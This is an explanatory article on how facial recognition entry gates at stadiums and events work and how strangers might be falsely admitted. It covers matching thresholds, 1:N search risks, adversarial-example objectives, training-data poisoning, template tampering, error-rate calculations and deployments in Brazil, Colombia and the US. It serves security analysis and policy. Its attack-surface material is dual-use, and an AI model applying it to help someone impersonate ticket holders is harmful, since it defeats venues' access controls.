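# Targeted misclassification against facial recognition whitelists at event entrances

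## How a face-matching gate decides whom to admit

Facial recognition software compares face images to establish or check who a person is. At the entrances of some stadiums, concert venues and tournaments, a camera photographs each arriving visitor, and the software compares the photograph with a stored list of people to admit, called a whitelist or allowlist. The dangerous error is mistaking a stranger for someone on the list. If the stranger deliberately makes the software mistake them for a particular listed person, the result is a targeted misclassification, and the attempt is called a targeted attack, or impersonation.

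### One visitor's path

In August 2023 Major League Baseball began testing walk-through lanes at the Philadelphia Phillies' stadium. To use them, a fan takes a selfie in the league's app. According to MLB (2023), the system converts the selfie into a numerical code, deletes the image and ties the code to the fan's account. Capturing a face and adding it to the whitelist is called enrolment. The code, which engineers call a template or an embedding, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a face.

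On the day of the game, the fan walks down the lane without stopping or taking out a phone. In a typical modern system, the software first finds the face in the camera's picture (detection). It then locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the nose, and shifts, turns and scales the face until they sit in standard positions (alignment). The neural network then computes a new template from the aligned face. Da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, counts about two million pixel values in the scene, five landmarks, 12,544 pixels in the aligned face (112 by 112), 512 numbers in the template and one final similarity score. Da Hora wants such systems abolished and uses the figures to show how much of a person they discard. The figures also matter for security, because anyone whose photograph yields roughly the right 512 numbers will match, whatever the face looks like to a human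 observer.

The preparatory steps substantially affect a system's performance. *CipherFace* (2025) cites research in which detection contributed up to 42% of a system's overall performance and alignment another 6%. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, report that extra alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a Google model, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard set of photo pairs, which cut the errors to about a third. A gate may also run presentation attack detection (PAD), a separate check that the camera is seeing a live, undisguised face rather than a photograph, screen or mask.

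If the fresh template is close enough to a stored one, the lane validates the fan's ticket and the fan keeps walking. If it is not, MLB can still admit the fan the older way, by scanning the ticket from the app. Attendants may ask anyone to wait. Enrolment alone does not get a fan in, because the account must also hold a ticket for that game.

### Similarity and the threshold

"Close enough" has an exact meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a gate template *a* and an enrolled template *b* is

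S = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of *a*'s numbers. S is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gate treats two templates as belonging to the same person when S exceeds a threshold τ.

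Suppose templates had three numbers instead of 512, τ were 0.72, and an enrolled visitor, Ana, had the template (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3. A stranger arrives whose face gives (2, −2, 1), also of length 3. The products add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so S = 4/9, or about 0.44, and the gate stays shut. A second stranger's face gives (6, 2, 3), of length 7. The products add up to 12 + 2 + 6 = 20, so S = 20/21, or about 0.95. The gate opens, even though the second stranger has done nothing to deceive it, because the network happens to place their face near Ana's.

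Ana then arrives in bad light, and the camera's picture of her gives (1, 4, 8), which has length 9. Her score is 22/27, or about 0.81. She gets in, but her score is lower than the stranger's, so the gate can't admit her and refuse him at any threshold. Accepting the stranger is a false match, and refusing Ana would be a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

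Real thresholds differ considerably. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a city surveillance system, returns a match above 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which searches event crowds for missing people, uses 0.72. Both compute 512-number templates with networks of the same family, ArcFace. At 0.35 the first stranger in the example would also have passed. Scores depend on the photographs and on how the network was trained, so the higher threshold is not necessarily twice as strict, and either threshold is hard to interpret without its error rates. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* chose its threshold using 200 test pairs, on which 93% of reported matches were right and the system found 81% of the true ones. That may be good enough for finding a lost child, where a false alarm only means that someone checks the wrong person. It is weak evidence for access control, and 200 pairs are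 too few to reveal an error that happens once in several thousand comparisons.

### One claimed name, or the whole list

A gate can match faces in two ways. In verification (1:1), the visitor claims an identity, say by presenting a ticket or card, and the software compares the face with that one enrolled person. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) sums this up as the question "Are you who you say you are?" In identification (1:N), the software searches all N people on the list without the visitor claiming an identity. A lane where visitors don't have to present a ticket is in effect doing a 1:N search, even if the operator calls it "authentication".

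A stranger who fails at a 1:1 gate can still pass at a 1:N gate. Suppose the toy list also includes Ben, whose template is (1, −2, 2). The first stranger scored only 0.44 against Ana, but he scores 8/9 (0.89) against Ben. If he holds Ana's ticket, a 1:1 gate rejects him, but a 1:N gate admits him as Ben even though he has never heard of Ben.

The closest official account of such a gate concerns aircraft boarding. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) describe a camera that replaces the boarding pass by searching a gallery of the passengers expected on the flight. The system generally grants access if the top candidate's score exceeds the threshold, and it identifies the visitor as that candidate even when the match is wrong. On visits to airports in June 2019, one of the investigators saw the camera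 accidentally capture airline staff standing near the gate and match them to passengers.

The same visits also revealed a less noticeable error, in which the gate matches one listed traveller to another. Both have a right to board, but the one whose identity has already been used may be refused on arriving later. This is a nuisance for a deliberate impostor because the rightful ticket holder's arrival can expose the fraud, though the impostor is already inside by then.

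A longer list gives a stranger more chances of matching someone on it by luck. But a 1:N search is harder to fool when an impostor must match one particular person by natural resemblance alone. Grother and colleagues give the example of a visitor who plans to overstay a visa and sends a confederate to board in his place. The search must match the confederate to that visitor and nobody else, and a person with the right face is hard to find.

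### Why a whitelist fails differently from a watchlist

Venues also use face recognition in the opposite way, to flag or refuse people on a watchlist. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) mentions a company that allegedly kept a lawyer out of its venues because her firm represented people suing it. NIST calls the two uses positive identification, where the operator expects the person to be in the database (such as for access to an office), and negative identification, where the operator expects them not to be (such as when a casino looks out for compulsive gamblers).

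A whitelist gate opens when the software matches a face to an approved person's stored picture. An unlisted person therefore needs a false match, which requires a face that the software measures as similar to an approved person's. Someone on a watchlist gets through if the software misses a match. A bad photograph makes a miss more likely, and so may anything else that makes the face differ from its owner's stored picture, but neither is enough to open a whitelist gate.

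The toy example shows how much harder it is to match someone else's record than to stop matching one's own. Three-number templates, once scaled to the same length, all lie on the surface of a ball. The templates that score above 0.72 against Ana's form a round patch covering (1 − 0.72)/2, or 14%, of the surface. A stranger must land in that patch to match Ana's record, while Ana can land anywhere on the other 86% to stop matching it. With 512 numbers the patch shrinks to a tiny fraction of the space, although real faces do not spread evenly over it, and relatives may sit close together. A high success rate for evading recognition, which many papers report, is therefore weak evidence that an attack can get someone through a whitelist gate.

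### Three goals, and two meanings of "label"

An untargeted attack, or dodging, succeeds when the attacker's score against their own record falls below τ. A targeted attack, or impersonation, succeeds when one chosen person has the highest score and that score exceeds τ. A break-in attack is intermediate in difficulty. It succeeds when the highest score over the entire list exceeds τ, whoever it belongs to, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Saha and Sim (2022) separate break-in from impersonation in *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, which considers a building where a guard stands next to the face recognition system. They tested synthesised variations of three attackers' faces against lists of mostly 40 people. Both attacks succeeded in some cases, but impersonation failed when the attacker and victim differed in sex or race.

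A 1:N gate admits anyone whose face matches someone on the whitelist. An attacker who impersonates a chosen person therefore also breaks in, so the same attempts produce at least as many break-ins as targeted impersonations. The break-in rate is the relevant figure for someone who only wants to attend the event. A 1:1 gate compares the face only with the ticket holder's, so the attacker must impersonate that person and only the targeted rate matters.

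The target label is the identity that a targeted attack aims for, but the literature uses "label" in two different ways. A closed-set classifier has one output for each person in its training data, and its label is the output with the highest score. It has no output for "none of these", so unless its designers add a cut-off, it assigns every stranger a listed person's name. An open-set matcher is usually not trained on the visitors' faces. It computes templates, and its label is the name stored with the nearest enrolled template, provided that the score clears the threshold. Its operators can add or remove a person without retraining it, which suits a list that changes with every event.

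An event gate that searches a list of templates performs open-set identification. The distinction between open-set and closed-set recognition is easily confused with the one between 1:1 and 1:N matching. Nazari and colleagues, for instance, treat "face identification" and closed-set recognition as the same thing.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, write out the attacker's problem for each case. Let x be the image of the attacker's face, f the neural network, δ the change that the attacker makes and M a mask that confines the change to a permitted area, such as a pair of spectacle frames. Against a closed-set classifier the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

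ℓ(f(x + Mδ), y_t)

where y_t is the target label and ℓ is the classifier's training loss, which is small when the output agrees with the label. Against an open-set matcher the quantity to minimise is

d(f(x + Mδ), f(x_t))

where x_t is the target's enrolled photograph and d is a distance such as 1 − S. In both cases a limit on the size of δ applies. An input found in this way is an adversarial example.

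Attack success rates can differ widely between closed-set and open-set systems. Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable, but their figures for attackers without inside knowledge are more mixed. Against a network called VGGFace, simulated stickers on the face defeated recognition in 5% of closed-set trials and 56% of open-set ones, while faint changes spread over the whole image did so in 40% of closed-set trials and 26% of open-set ones. All of these were dodging attacks. Many papers test closed-set classifiers, but most gates presumably run open-set matchers, so a reader should check which system a success rate describes before applying it to a stadium.

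### Where a stranger can become an approved visitor

The gate's whole test is S(f(x), b) > τ, and each symbol in it is a place where somebody could interfere.

The image x starts with the face shown to the camera. An impostor may rely on natural resemblance, or may mount a presentation attack using cosmetics, a mask or a photograph. Grother and colleagues point out that an impostor who mounts a presentation attack has to match the intended identity and also defeat presentation attack detection (PAD), if the gate has it switched on. The sensor then sends the image to the computer. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, lists the injection of a previously captured signal among the risks, and secure transmission as a countermeasure. An attacker who injects a signal needs no disguise, because the false image is not shown to the camera.

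An attacker can interfere with the network f during training. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts corrupted data into the training set. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the network match a chosen person or trigger to a chosen identity.

Tampering with the enrolled template b may be the most direct attack. An impostor who inserts a template of their own face under an approved name does not need to fool the matcher, because their face will correctly match that template. The FIDIS threat list includes this attack and collusion, in which an authorised user knowingly helps the impostor. It also includes changes to the decision policy, and lowering τ would be one.

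The attendant comes last and can overrule the formula, which does not include human judgment. Grother and colleagues expect that a confederate whom the camera rejects might appeal to airline staff, who would check documents and appearance and probably let the person board. Strengthening one component therefore adds limited safety if another stays weak. Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks* also draws this point from the Europol report. But Europol cautions that most of the vulnerabilities academics describe are still being tested in laboratories.

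### What the attacker knows, and how many tries there are

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the image affects the score. A black-box attacker has no such access. Tong and colleagues add intermediate cases, in which the attacker knows only the training data or only the network's architecture. They found that knowing the architecture helps the attacker much more than knowing the training data.

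A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is to work on substitute models and hope that the result transfers to the target. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation method, optimises its images against three models the attacker holds, then tries them on a system the attacker has no access to. The second is to query the target repeatedly and learn from its responses. Saha and Sim assumed an attacker of this kind, who sees the best-matching identity and its score after every attempt.

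A visitor at a turnstile sees whether the gate opens but usually gets no score, and each attempt takes place in front of other people. This makes slow trial and error at the gate unattractive and favours attackers who can prepare elsewhere on a copy of the system or a good substitute. FIDIS recommends locking an account after a number of failed attempts, which works at a 1:1 gate because every failure counts against the name on the ticket. At a 1:N gate, a rejected stranger has claimed no name, so there is no account to lock, and staff have to limit further tries by noticing when the same person comes back.

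## Face recognition at the entrances of large events

Event organisers use face recognition at entrances to replace tickets for ordinary spectators, speed up an optional lane, check the credentials of staff and journalists, or control access to VIP and other restricted areas. Brazil's football stadiums are a well-documented example of the first use, because a law made biometric entry compulsory there and the data protection authority then examined how clubs implemented it.

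### Brazil's compulsory gates

*Como a tecnologia mudou a experiência do torcedor nos estádios* (Gomes, 2026) dates the first Brazilian tests to the 2019 Copa América. Brazil adopted its General Sports Law in 2023 (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023). Article 148 requires sports arenas that hold more than 20,000 people to have cameras on the turnstiles, biometric identification of spectators and a control centre equipped to enrol spectators. Under Article 158, an arena must refuse entry to anyone over 16 who has not enrolled. The law does not mention faces, so fingerprints would presumably satisfy it too, although Gomes and other press accounts say it requires facial recognition.

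Arenas had two years to comply. Sumsub's *Facial Biometrics Made Obligatory for Entry to Major Stadiums Across Brazil* (2025) gives the deadline as 14 June 2025, but it could be a day later, because the official gazette, Diário Oficial da União, published *Lei nº 14.597, de 14 de junho de 2023* (2023) on 15 June 2023.

Many clubs adopted face recognition early. A technical note by ANPD (2025), Brazil's data protection authority, reproduces a 2024 list of 22 stadium projects from the research project O Panóptico. Eighteen were in use, two were in testing and two were under study. The largest stadium, the Maracanã in Rio de Janeiro, holds 78,838 people. Three of the systems in use were at stadiums with fewer than 20,000 places, which the law does not cover.

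To buy a ticket, a fan opens an account with the club or its ticketing company, gives a name, tax number and contact details, and has their face captured. The system links the face template to the tax number and to the ticket's gate, sector and seat. On match day, the software at the turnstile checks whether the visitor is the person who bought the ticket. In 2024 the top division drew an average of 25,774 paying spectators per match, so a club's system makes thousands of comparisons in an evening.

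The same turnstile also checks whether a court or another authority has banned the fan from sports events, so it enforces both a whitelist and a watchlist. ANPD does not explain how the two lists interact. If the ban is only a mark on the fan's account, a banned fan whom the software mistakes for someone else escapes the ban.

Clubs also want to stop touts. Palmeiras, a São Paulo club, gives this as one reason for its system, and China's real-name rules for concerts have a similar aim. Once a ticket is tied to a face, the buyer can't pass it on, even as a gift. This gives some people a motive for a targeted attack, because anyone who buys from a tout holds a ticket in another person's name.

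The clubs rarely run the technology themselves. Ticketing companies often supply the enrolment software, store the templates and provide the equipment for the gate check. State governments manage some stadiums, including the Mangueirão in Belém and the Arena Castelão in Fortaleza. When ANPD studied the clubs' ticket sites, it couldn't tell which organisation was responsible for which step. This is a security problem as well as a privacy one, because somebody could alter the whitelist through any organisation with write access to the templates. ANPD recommends strict access permissions, encryption, user monitoring and vulnerability tests.

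### Trials in Colombia

Colombian clubs began much smaller trials in September 2026. On 3 September, Pabón (2026), in *¡Adiós a la boleta! DIM implementará reconocimiento facial*, reported that Independiente Medellín would let selected fans into the Atanasio Girardot stadium without a paper ticket or QR code. Vela Hoyos (2026), in *DIM probará ingreso con reconocimiento facial en el Atanasio*, said there would be 1,000 of them and that the aims were faster entry and better security. García (2026), in *Son brasileros y colombianos quienes montaron la identificación facial*, reported that Bepass, which has experience in large Brazilian stadiums, set up the system with its partner Sports Crowd.

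The trial took place on 22 September, in the stand where the club's largest organised supporters' group gathers. According to El País' *Independiente Medellín y una nueva medida en el Atanasio Girardot* (2026), the 1,000 fans were to start passing through the turnstiles at 5:15 pm, and the match began at 6:00. If they all entered before kick-off, the turnstiles together admitted about 22 people a minute. The stand usually holds more than 5,000 people, and admitting 5,000 in the same 45 minutes would require about 111 a minute. The speed of a single lane can't be calculated from these figures without the number of turnstiles.

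El País calls this the first such system in Colombian football, but a second club had planned a trial for the same day. In Bogotá, Santa Fe chose 1,000 adult season-ticket holders from one stand to test a system called FacePass (Becerra, 2026, *El Campín probará el reconocimiento facial*). A mass brawl between rival fans at the stadium a month earlier had prompted the trial. Carlos Leguizamón, vice-president of technology at BeatHub, the company in charge of the trial, told Castro (2026, *Un mes después de los disturbios, Bogotá inicia identificación biométrica*) that he wanted a record of each visitor's face, name, ticket and time of entry, for use if something went wrong. A third club, América de Cali, scheduled a trial for 29 October (El País, 2026, *América hará piloto de identificación biométrica en el Estadio Olímpico Pascual Guerrero*).

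Leguizamón also compared neighbouring countries. Chile has a single national register of fans, which stadiums have begun to use. In Argentina, each club makes its own arrangements, and River Plate members use biometric entry at its stadium. He said biometric entry was compulsory at every match in Brazil, but Article 148 does not go that far.

A trial with 1,000 willing fans can show whether registered people get in quickly, but organisers can test whether the system keeps unregistered people out only by sending some to the gate as well. None of these reports mentions such a test.

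### Fast lanes, credentials and private boxes

Some baseball stadiums in the United States offer face entry as an option. The walk-through lanes in Philadelphia are part of a system called Go-Ahead Entry. *Moving Goalposts*, Privacy International's study of face recognition in sport, lists it among the systems that operators present as voluntary. Haseley's *Your Face Is a Ticket* reports that the New York Mets let fans into their stadium, Citi Field, without traditional tickets.

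Such systems can collect many faces. Orrick's *Facial Recognition Technology Use in Stadiums* (2025), a law firm's overview, summarises a 2024 lawsuit whose plaintiffs alleged that one sports venue had scanned more than 100,000 visitors since 2021. This figure does not give the size of any whitelist.

Haseley reports that the National Football League (NFL) uses face recognition to control access to restricted areas inside stadiums, where a venue would normally check the passes of staff, journalists and contractors. A list of accredited people is likely to be far shorter than a list of spectators, and their employers can vouch for them. However, a false match could do more harm because it might let a stranger reach the players or the control rooms.

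There is less evidence about the 2026 World Cup. Manfrin (2026) wrote in a guest column during the tournament, *Copa do Mundo coloca em teste os limites do reconhecimento facial*, that biometric access control was part of the host cities' plans in the United States, Mexico and Canada. He expected more than six million spectators. The column is an opinion piece about plans, so it is weak evidence of what happened at any particular gate.

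Stadiums that use face recognition don't necessarily use it in their VIP areas. The Arena MRV in Belo Horizonte has used face recognition since 2023, according to the list that ANPD reproduces. Its rules for private boxes (Arena MRV, 2024) make each box holder responsible for controlling their own guests, either directly or by hiring security staff or hosts. Guests may walk around the floor with their ticket and, if the stadium requires it, a wristband. Someone who has got past the turnstile therefore meets a second check that depends on tickets and wristbands, which people can hand to each other, and on the attention of whoever is at the door.

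### Which gates search a list

Operators seldom disclose whether they use verification (1:1) or identification (1:N), and the term "verification" doesn't reliably indicate a 1:1 system. ANPD describes verification as checking whether a person exists or is enrolled, which doesn't require the visitor to claim an identity. What the visitor has to present is a better clue, since a face alone implies a 1:N search.

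| Deployment | What the visitor presents | People on the list | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian stadiums | A face, in ANPD's account | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, probably 1:N |
| Medellín trial | A face | 1,000 | Undisclosed, probably 1:N |
| Bogotá trial | Undisclosed | 1,000 | Undisclosed |
| Cali trial | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Major League Baseball's Go-Ahead Entry | A face | Undisclosed | 1:N in effect |
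| Citi Field | A face in place of the ticket | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, probably 1:N |
| NFL restricted areas | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| 2026 World Cup | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The software may search fewer people than are enrolled. Brazilian systems link each template to a match ticket and a gate, so a turnstile could search only the people due at that gate. A stranger would then have fewer people to match by chance, but the system would refuse fans who go to the wrong entrance. There is no public information on whether any Brazilian stadium does this.

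### Why a stadium gate is harder than an office door

Leguizamón told Castro that similar systems are already common in office buildings and car parks. But an office can photograph each new employee in person, under its own lighting, and retake a poor picture. Fans usually enrol on a phone, where nobody from the club sees who is in front of the camera, so people could enrol the wrong face. Clubs may have little time to check enrolments, because Brazilian law, as published by the Câmara dos Deputados, lets them open ticket sales as late as 48 hours before a match, and first-time buyers enrol during the purchase.

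Conditions at the gate are also worse. In Medellín the sun sets at about six in late September, so the light was fading as the fans arrived. An outdoor camera may have to compare a face in low sun or under floodlights with a selfie taken indoors. Supporters also wear hats, scarves and face paint, which cover some of the features that the software measures. A club can ask people to take off a hat, but it can't easily ask them to wash off face paint. All of this lowers the scores of genuine fans, and an operator may be tempted to lower the threshold in response.

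Large crowds add to the temptation to lower the match threshold. If the gates wrongly refused 2% of spectators, an assumed figure, at a football match with the Brazilian average attendance of 25,774, they would refuse about 515 people. At one minute per case, attendants would need more than eight and a half hours in total to sort these out. If everyone arrived in the last hour before kick-off, this would fully occupy nine attendants. Lowering the threshold until the gates refused only 1% would free about half of them, but it would also raise the false match rate, which would not be visible in the queue.

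Time pressure also limits presentation attack detection (PAD). A bank's app can prompt a customer to blink or turn their head, but doing this at a turnstile would delay everybody. In a walk-through lane, the system has to determine from a few frames whether a face is live.

Staff and equipment change more often at events than in offices. Events depend on temporary staff, who may never have seen the regular visitors and who also make mistakes. Some organisers rent the gates or use a supplier's equipment for a single trial, and a club that plays in a state-run arena relies on cameras that someone else installed. These operators may not know what match threshold the supplier set or whether presentation attack detection (PAD) is on.

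### Consent and the second lane

Privacy law often forces a venue to keep an entrance without face recognition. ANPD's reasoning is that consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it, and a fan who must either agree or stay outside cannot. Several Brazilian clubs asked for consent when they enrolled fans, but ANPD found it defective and also unnecessary, since the clubs could rely on their legal obligation under the General Sports Law. An adult who declines face recognition therefore has no right to another lane at a large Brazilian stadium that has chosen face recognition as its biometric check. Data Privacy Brasil (2023), a data rights organisation, had objected to Article 148 while it was still a bill, calling it unconstitutional and incompatible with data protection.

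Even in Brazil, the gates need an alternative for children, because the duty to enrol applies only to people over 16. Brasil de Fato reports O Panóptico's criticism that the systems also collect children's faces. In a second technical note, ANPD (2025) mentions its earlier proposal to open inspection proceedings against clubs. Por Dentro de Minas names 23 clubs that the inspection covers, and the data protection company Brownpipe reports that ANPD gave the clubs 20 working days to publish clear information about enrolment.

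Where no law makes face entry compulsory, operators usually need consent. Orrick explains that under European data protection law, a private business will in most cases need explicit consent and a formal risk assessment. In the United States, the rules vary by state and city. Illinois requires informed written consent and lets individuals sue. New York City requires businesses to disclose that they use face recognition, and Portland, Oregon, bans private operators from using it in places open to the public.

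In Europe, a working alternative to face recognition can be an argument against using it. According to Privacy International, data protection authorities intervened after the football clubs Valencia and Osasuna in Spain and Metz in France tried biometric systems. The authorities concluded that face recognition was not necessary, partly because digital tickets already worked and were less intrusive. They also doubted that fans under pressure to take part could consent freely.

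At a gate where face recognition is optional, someone who has borrowed a friend's ticket can use the ticket lane instead, so mainly people without tickets have a reason to fool the camera. If every adult must use face recognition, anyone with a ticket in another person's name has to get past the matcher or persuade an attendant.

Privacy rules also affect what investigators can establish afterwards. If the software admits a stranger as Ana, the log will show that Ana entered at 5:20 pm. Only the picture from the gate could reveal the mistake, and an operator that follows Orrick's advice will delete biometric data once it no longer needs them. Colorado requires policies on retention and deletion. Leguizamón's plan for Bogotá gives a reason to keep data, because a record of who entered is useful after a brawl only if it still exists. In Brazil, ANPD found that fans had difficulty learning how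 long clubs would process their biometric data, so outsiders cannot tell how far back a club could check.

### What operators do not publish

None of these operators appears to have published the threshold it uses at its gates, its false match rate, its PAD results or the outcome of any test attack. Their public statements are about convenience. A vice-president of Internacional, a club in Porto Alegre, told Gomes that face recognition had made entry faster and safer, but gave no figure for either. Privacy International found that limited transparency was common across countries.

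A police watchlist system produced more than 2,000 false matches at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, according to Privacy International. This is one of the few public error counts from a football event, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a whitelist gate would admit strangers, because the list, the cameras and probably the threshold were different.

Operators may not know their own false match rate. A fan the gate wrongly refuses will complain, but a stranger it wrongly admits leaves an ordinary entry record. Unless the real ticket holder turns up later, only a deliberate test or a review of the gate photos would reveal the error.

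Operators have a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, since an attacker could use it to work out how close a disguise has to come. The case is much weaker for error rates and a summary of attack tests, because an operator could publish these without revealing settings. Regulators have not clearly asked for either. The impact reports that ANPD expects from clubs must cover security measures and risks, but its list of required contents doesn't mention false match rates or trials with impostors. Orrick advises venues to audit how well their systems work, and notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against a face recognition company for false claims about its software's performance. Outsiders estimating the risk at a particular stadium have to use error rates from tests of other systems, usually under easier conditions than those at a turnstile before kick-off.

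## Calculations of how often a stranger matches someone on the list

Published error rates often describe a single comparison between two faces. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. A gate that searches a whole list makes thousands of comparisons for each visitor, so the chance of at least one false match is much larger than the FMR. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unlisted visitors whom the software wrongly matches to someone on the list.

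### From one comparison to a whole list

Suppose a gate compares a stranger with N enrolled people. Each comparison wrongly passes with probability FMR, so it correctly fails with probability 1 − FMR. The gate stays shut only if all N comparisons fail. If the result of one comparison gives no information about the others, the probabilities multiply, and the gate stays shut with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Therefore

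FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives this formula and a shortcut, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, which works when the product is far below 1.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, notes that Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, but a phone only has to tell a stranger from its owner. At an FMR of one in a million, a list of 50,000 people gives an FPIR of 5% by the shortcut and 4.9% by the exact formula. About one stranger in 20 would get in without any disguise, by resembling someone on the list.

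To keep the FPIR at 0.1% for the same list, the operator needs an FMR of 1 − 0.999^(1/50,000), or about 2 in 100 million, which is 50 times stricter than one in a million.

| People compared with the visitor | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 | FPIR at 1 in a million | FPIR at 2 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ticket holder) | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.000002% |
| 1,000 (the Medellín trial) | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.002% |
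| 2,500 (one of 20 equal gates) | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 78,838 (a full Maracanã) | 55% | 7.6% | 0.16% |

The number of strangers admitted also depends on how many try, which cannot be calculated. NIST gives the example of a casino that looks for 500 known cheats among 10,000 visitors a day. At an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is only 1 in 2,000, but almost every visitor is unlisted, so staff can expect five false alarms a day. At a whitelist gate, most visitors are on the list. If 100 strangers tried a gate with 50,000 people enrolled at the same FMR, about five would get in, and the chance that all 100 failed would be under 1%.

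A gate can also shorten the list by admitting each identity only once. When half the crowd is inside, only 25,000 unused identities remain, and a stranger's chance of matching an unused identity falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%.

### Binding the face to one ticket

The easiest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to ask for the ticket first, so that the system compares the face only with the ticket holder's enrolled photo. N is then 1, and the stranger's chance of matching returns to one in a million, however many people have enrolled. With 50,000 people on the list, an operator who relied on the threshold alone would need an FMR of 2 in 100 billion to get the same protection.

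The stranger also needs somebody else's ticket, which a gate that searches the whole list doesn't require. The one-in-a-million chance assumes that the ticket is unrelated to the stranger's face. This holds for someone who buys a ticket from a tout, because the name on it is arbitrary, but someone who borrows a brother's ticket has a much better chance of matching. Someone who can choose among 100 tickets has 100 faces to match, which restores some of the advantage of a long list.

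Ticket binding is less convenient because visitors must take out a phone or card. Dividing the list by gate is a compromise. With 20 equal gates and an FMR of one in a million, a stranger's chance of matching someone falls from 4.9% to 0.25%.

### What a stricter threshold costs

A stricter threshold causes more wrong refusals, which the false non-match rate (FNMR) measures in single comparisons. For searches, NIST uses the false negative identification rate (FNIR), the share of listed people whom a search fails to return above the threshold.

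NIST's tests suggest that, with good photographs, a good algorithm can use a very strict threshold and still recognise nearly everyone on the list. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's software had an FNIR of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%. At that rate, a gate would wrongly refuse 75 of 50,000 listed visitors. Algorithms have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, reports that its latest entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when searching visa photographs for matches to border photographs. The company doesn't give the error rate itself, so the improvement can't be converted into a number of refused visitors.

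An average algorithm would wrongly refuse more visitors. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports the 2026 results of a newcomer that ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms at comparing pairs of border photographs. Its FNMR was 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million. With 50,000 visitors, that would mean about 540 wrong refusals. A gate that searched the whole list at this threshold would still admit 4.9% of strangers. Reaching an FPIR of 0.1% would require a stricter threshold, which would increase the number of wrong refusals.

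Old software has a much worse trade-off between missed matches and false matches. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 accepted them as the same man at thresholds where fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would match. Two algorithms from 2014 did not match them. Lowering their thresholds enough to accept the pair would have raised the FMR to 0.2% for one and 48% for the other. A stadium still running the original software on gates it bought years ago therefore can't assume its error rates match those of the best current algorithms.

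Visa and border photographs are also easier to compare than pictures of people walking through a gate. Grother shows that the FNMR and FMR both rise as the head turns away from the camera, and that two different people can get a high score when one of the images is only 32 by 24 pixels. A threshold chosen on good portraits may therefore let in more strangers than planned when the camera picks up small, distant or turned faces. The size of this effect is uncertain. NIST finds that poor photographs can raise or lower differences in false positives, depending on the algorithm, and calls for more work.

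### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that the software performs N separate comparisons, which isn't true of some products. NIST describes algorithms that adjust each score according to the other scores in the search, and others that arrange the templates in a graph and examine only part of it. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the list grows. Multiplying a 1:1 error rate by 50,000 would greatly exaggerate the risk for those algorithms, so NIST advises testing the search itself.

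Even where the software does make N separate comparisons, the results are linked because they all involve the same stranger. Someone whose face resembles one enrolled person is more likely than average to resemble another. Suppose that half of all strangers have an FMR of 1.9 in a million against the people on a list, and the other half have an FMR of 0.1 in a million. The average is still one in a million. With 50,000 people enrolled, strangers in the first group get in 9.1% of the time and those in the second 0.5%. The overall rate is 4.8%, almost the same as the formula gives, but far from the rate for either group. An attacker who knew which group they were in would have an advantage that the overall rate doesn't reflect.

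False match rates vary with sex, age and origin. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined people from 24 countries in seven regions. According to NIST's summary, the work used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False matches were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, except with some algorithms developed in Asia and some built for 1:N searches.

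A single algorithm's FMR varies widely between demographic groups. NIST set one product's threshold to give an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. Among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one comparison in 16,000 was a false match, compared with one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these tests compare high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, so bad lighting alone does not account for the differences. NIST attributes them to similar anatomy and to training sets that contain too few people from some groups.

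In NIST's 1:N test, one algorithm returned a false match for one in 16 East Asian women and about one in 1,300 Eastern European men. These rates exaggerate the difference between the groups, because the gallery contained 94,115 of the women and only 17,188 of the men. Dividing each rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery, as NIST does to estimate the underlying false match rate (FMR), reduces the gap from about 80-fold to about 15-fold. False matches between people from different groups were perhaps 10 to 100 times rarer than those within a group.

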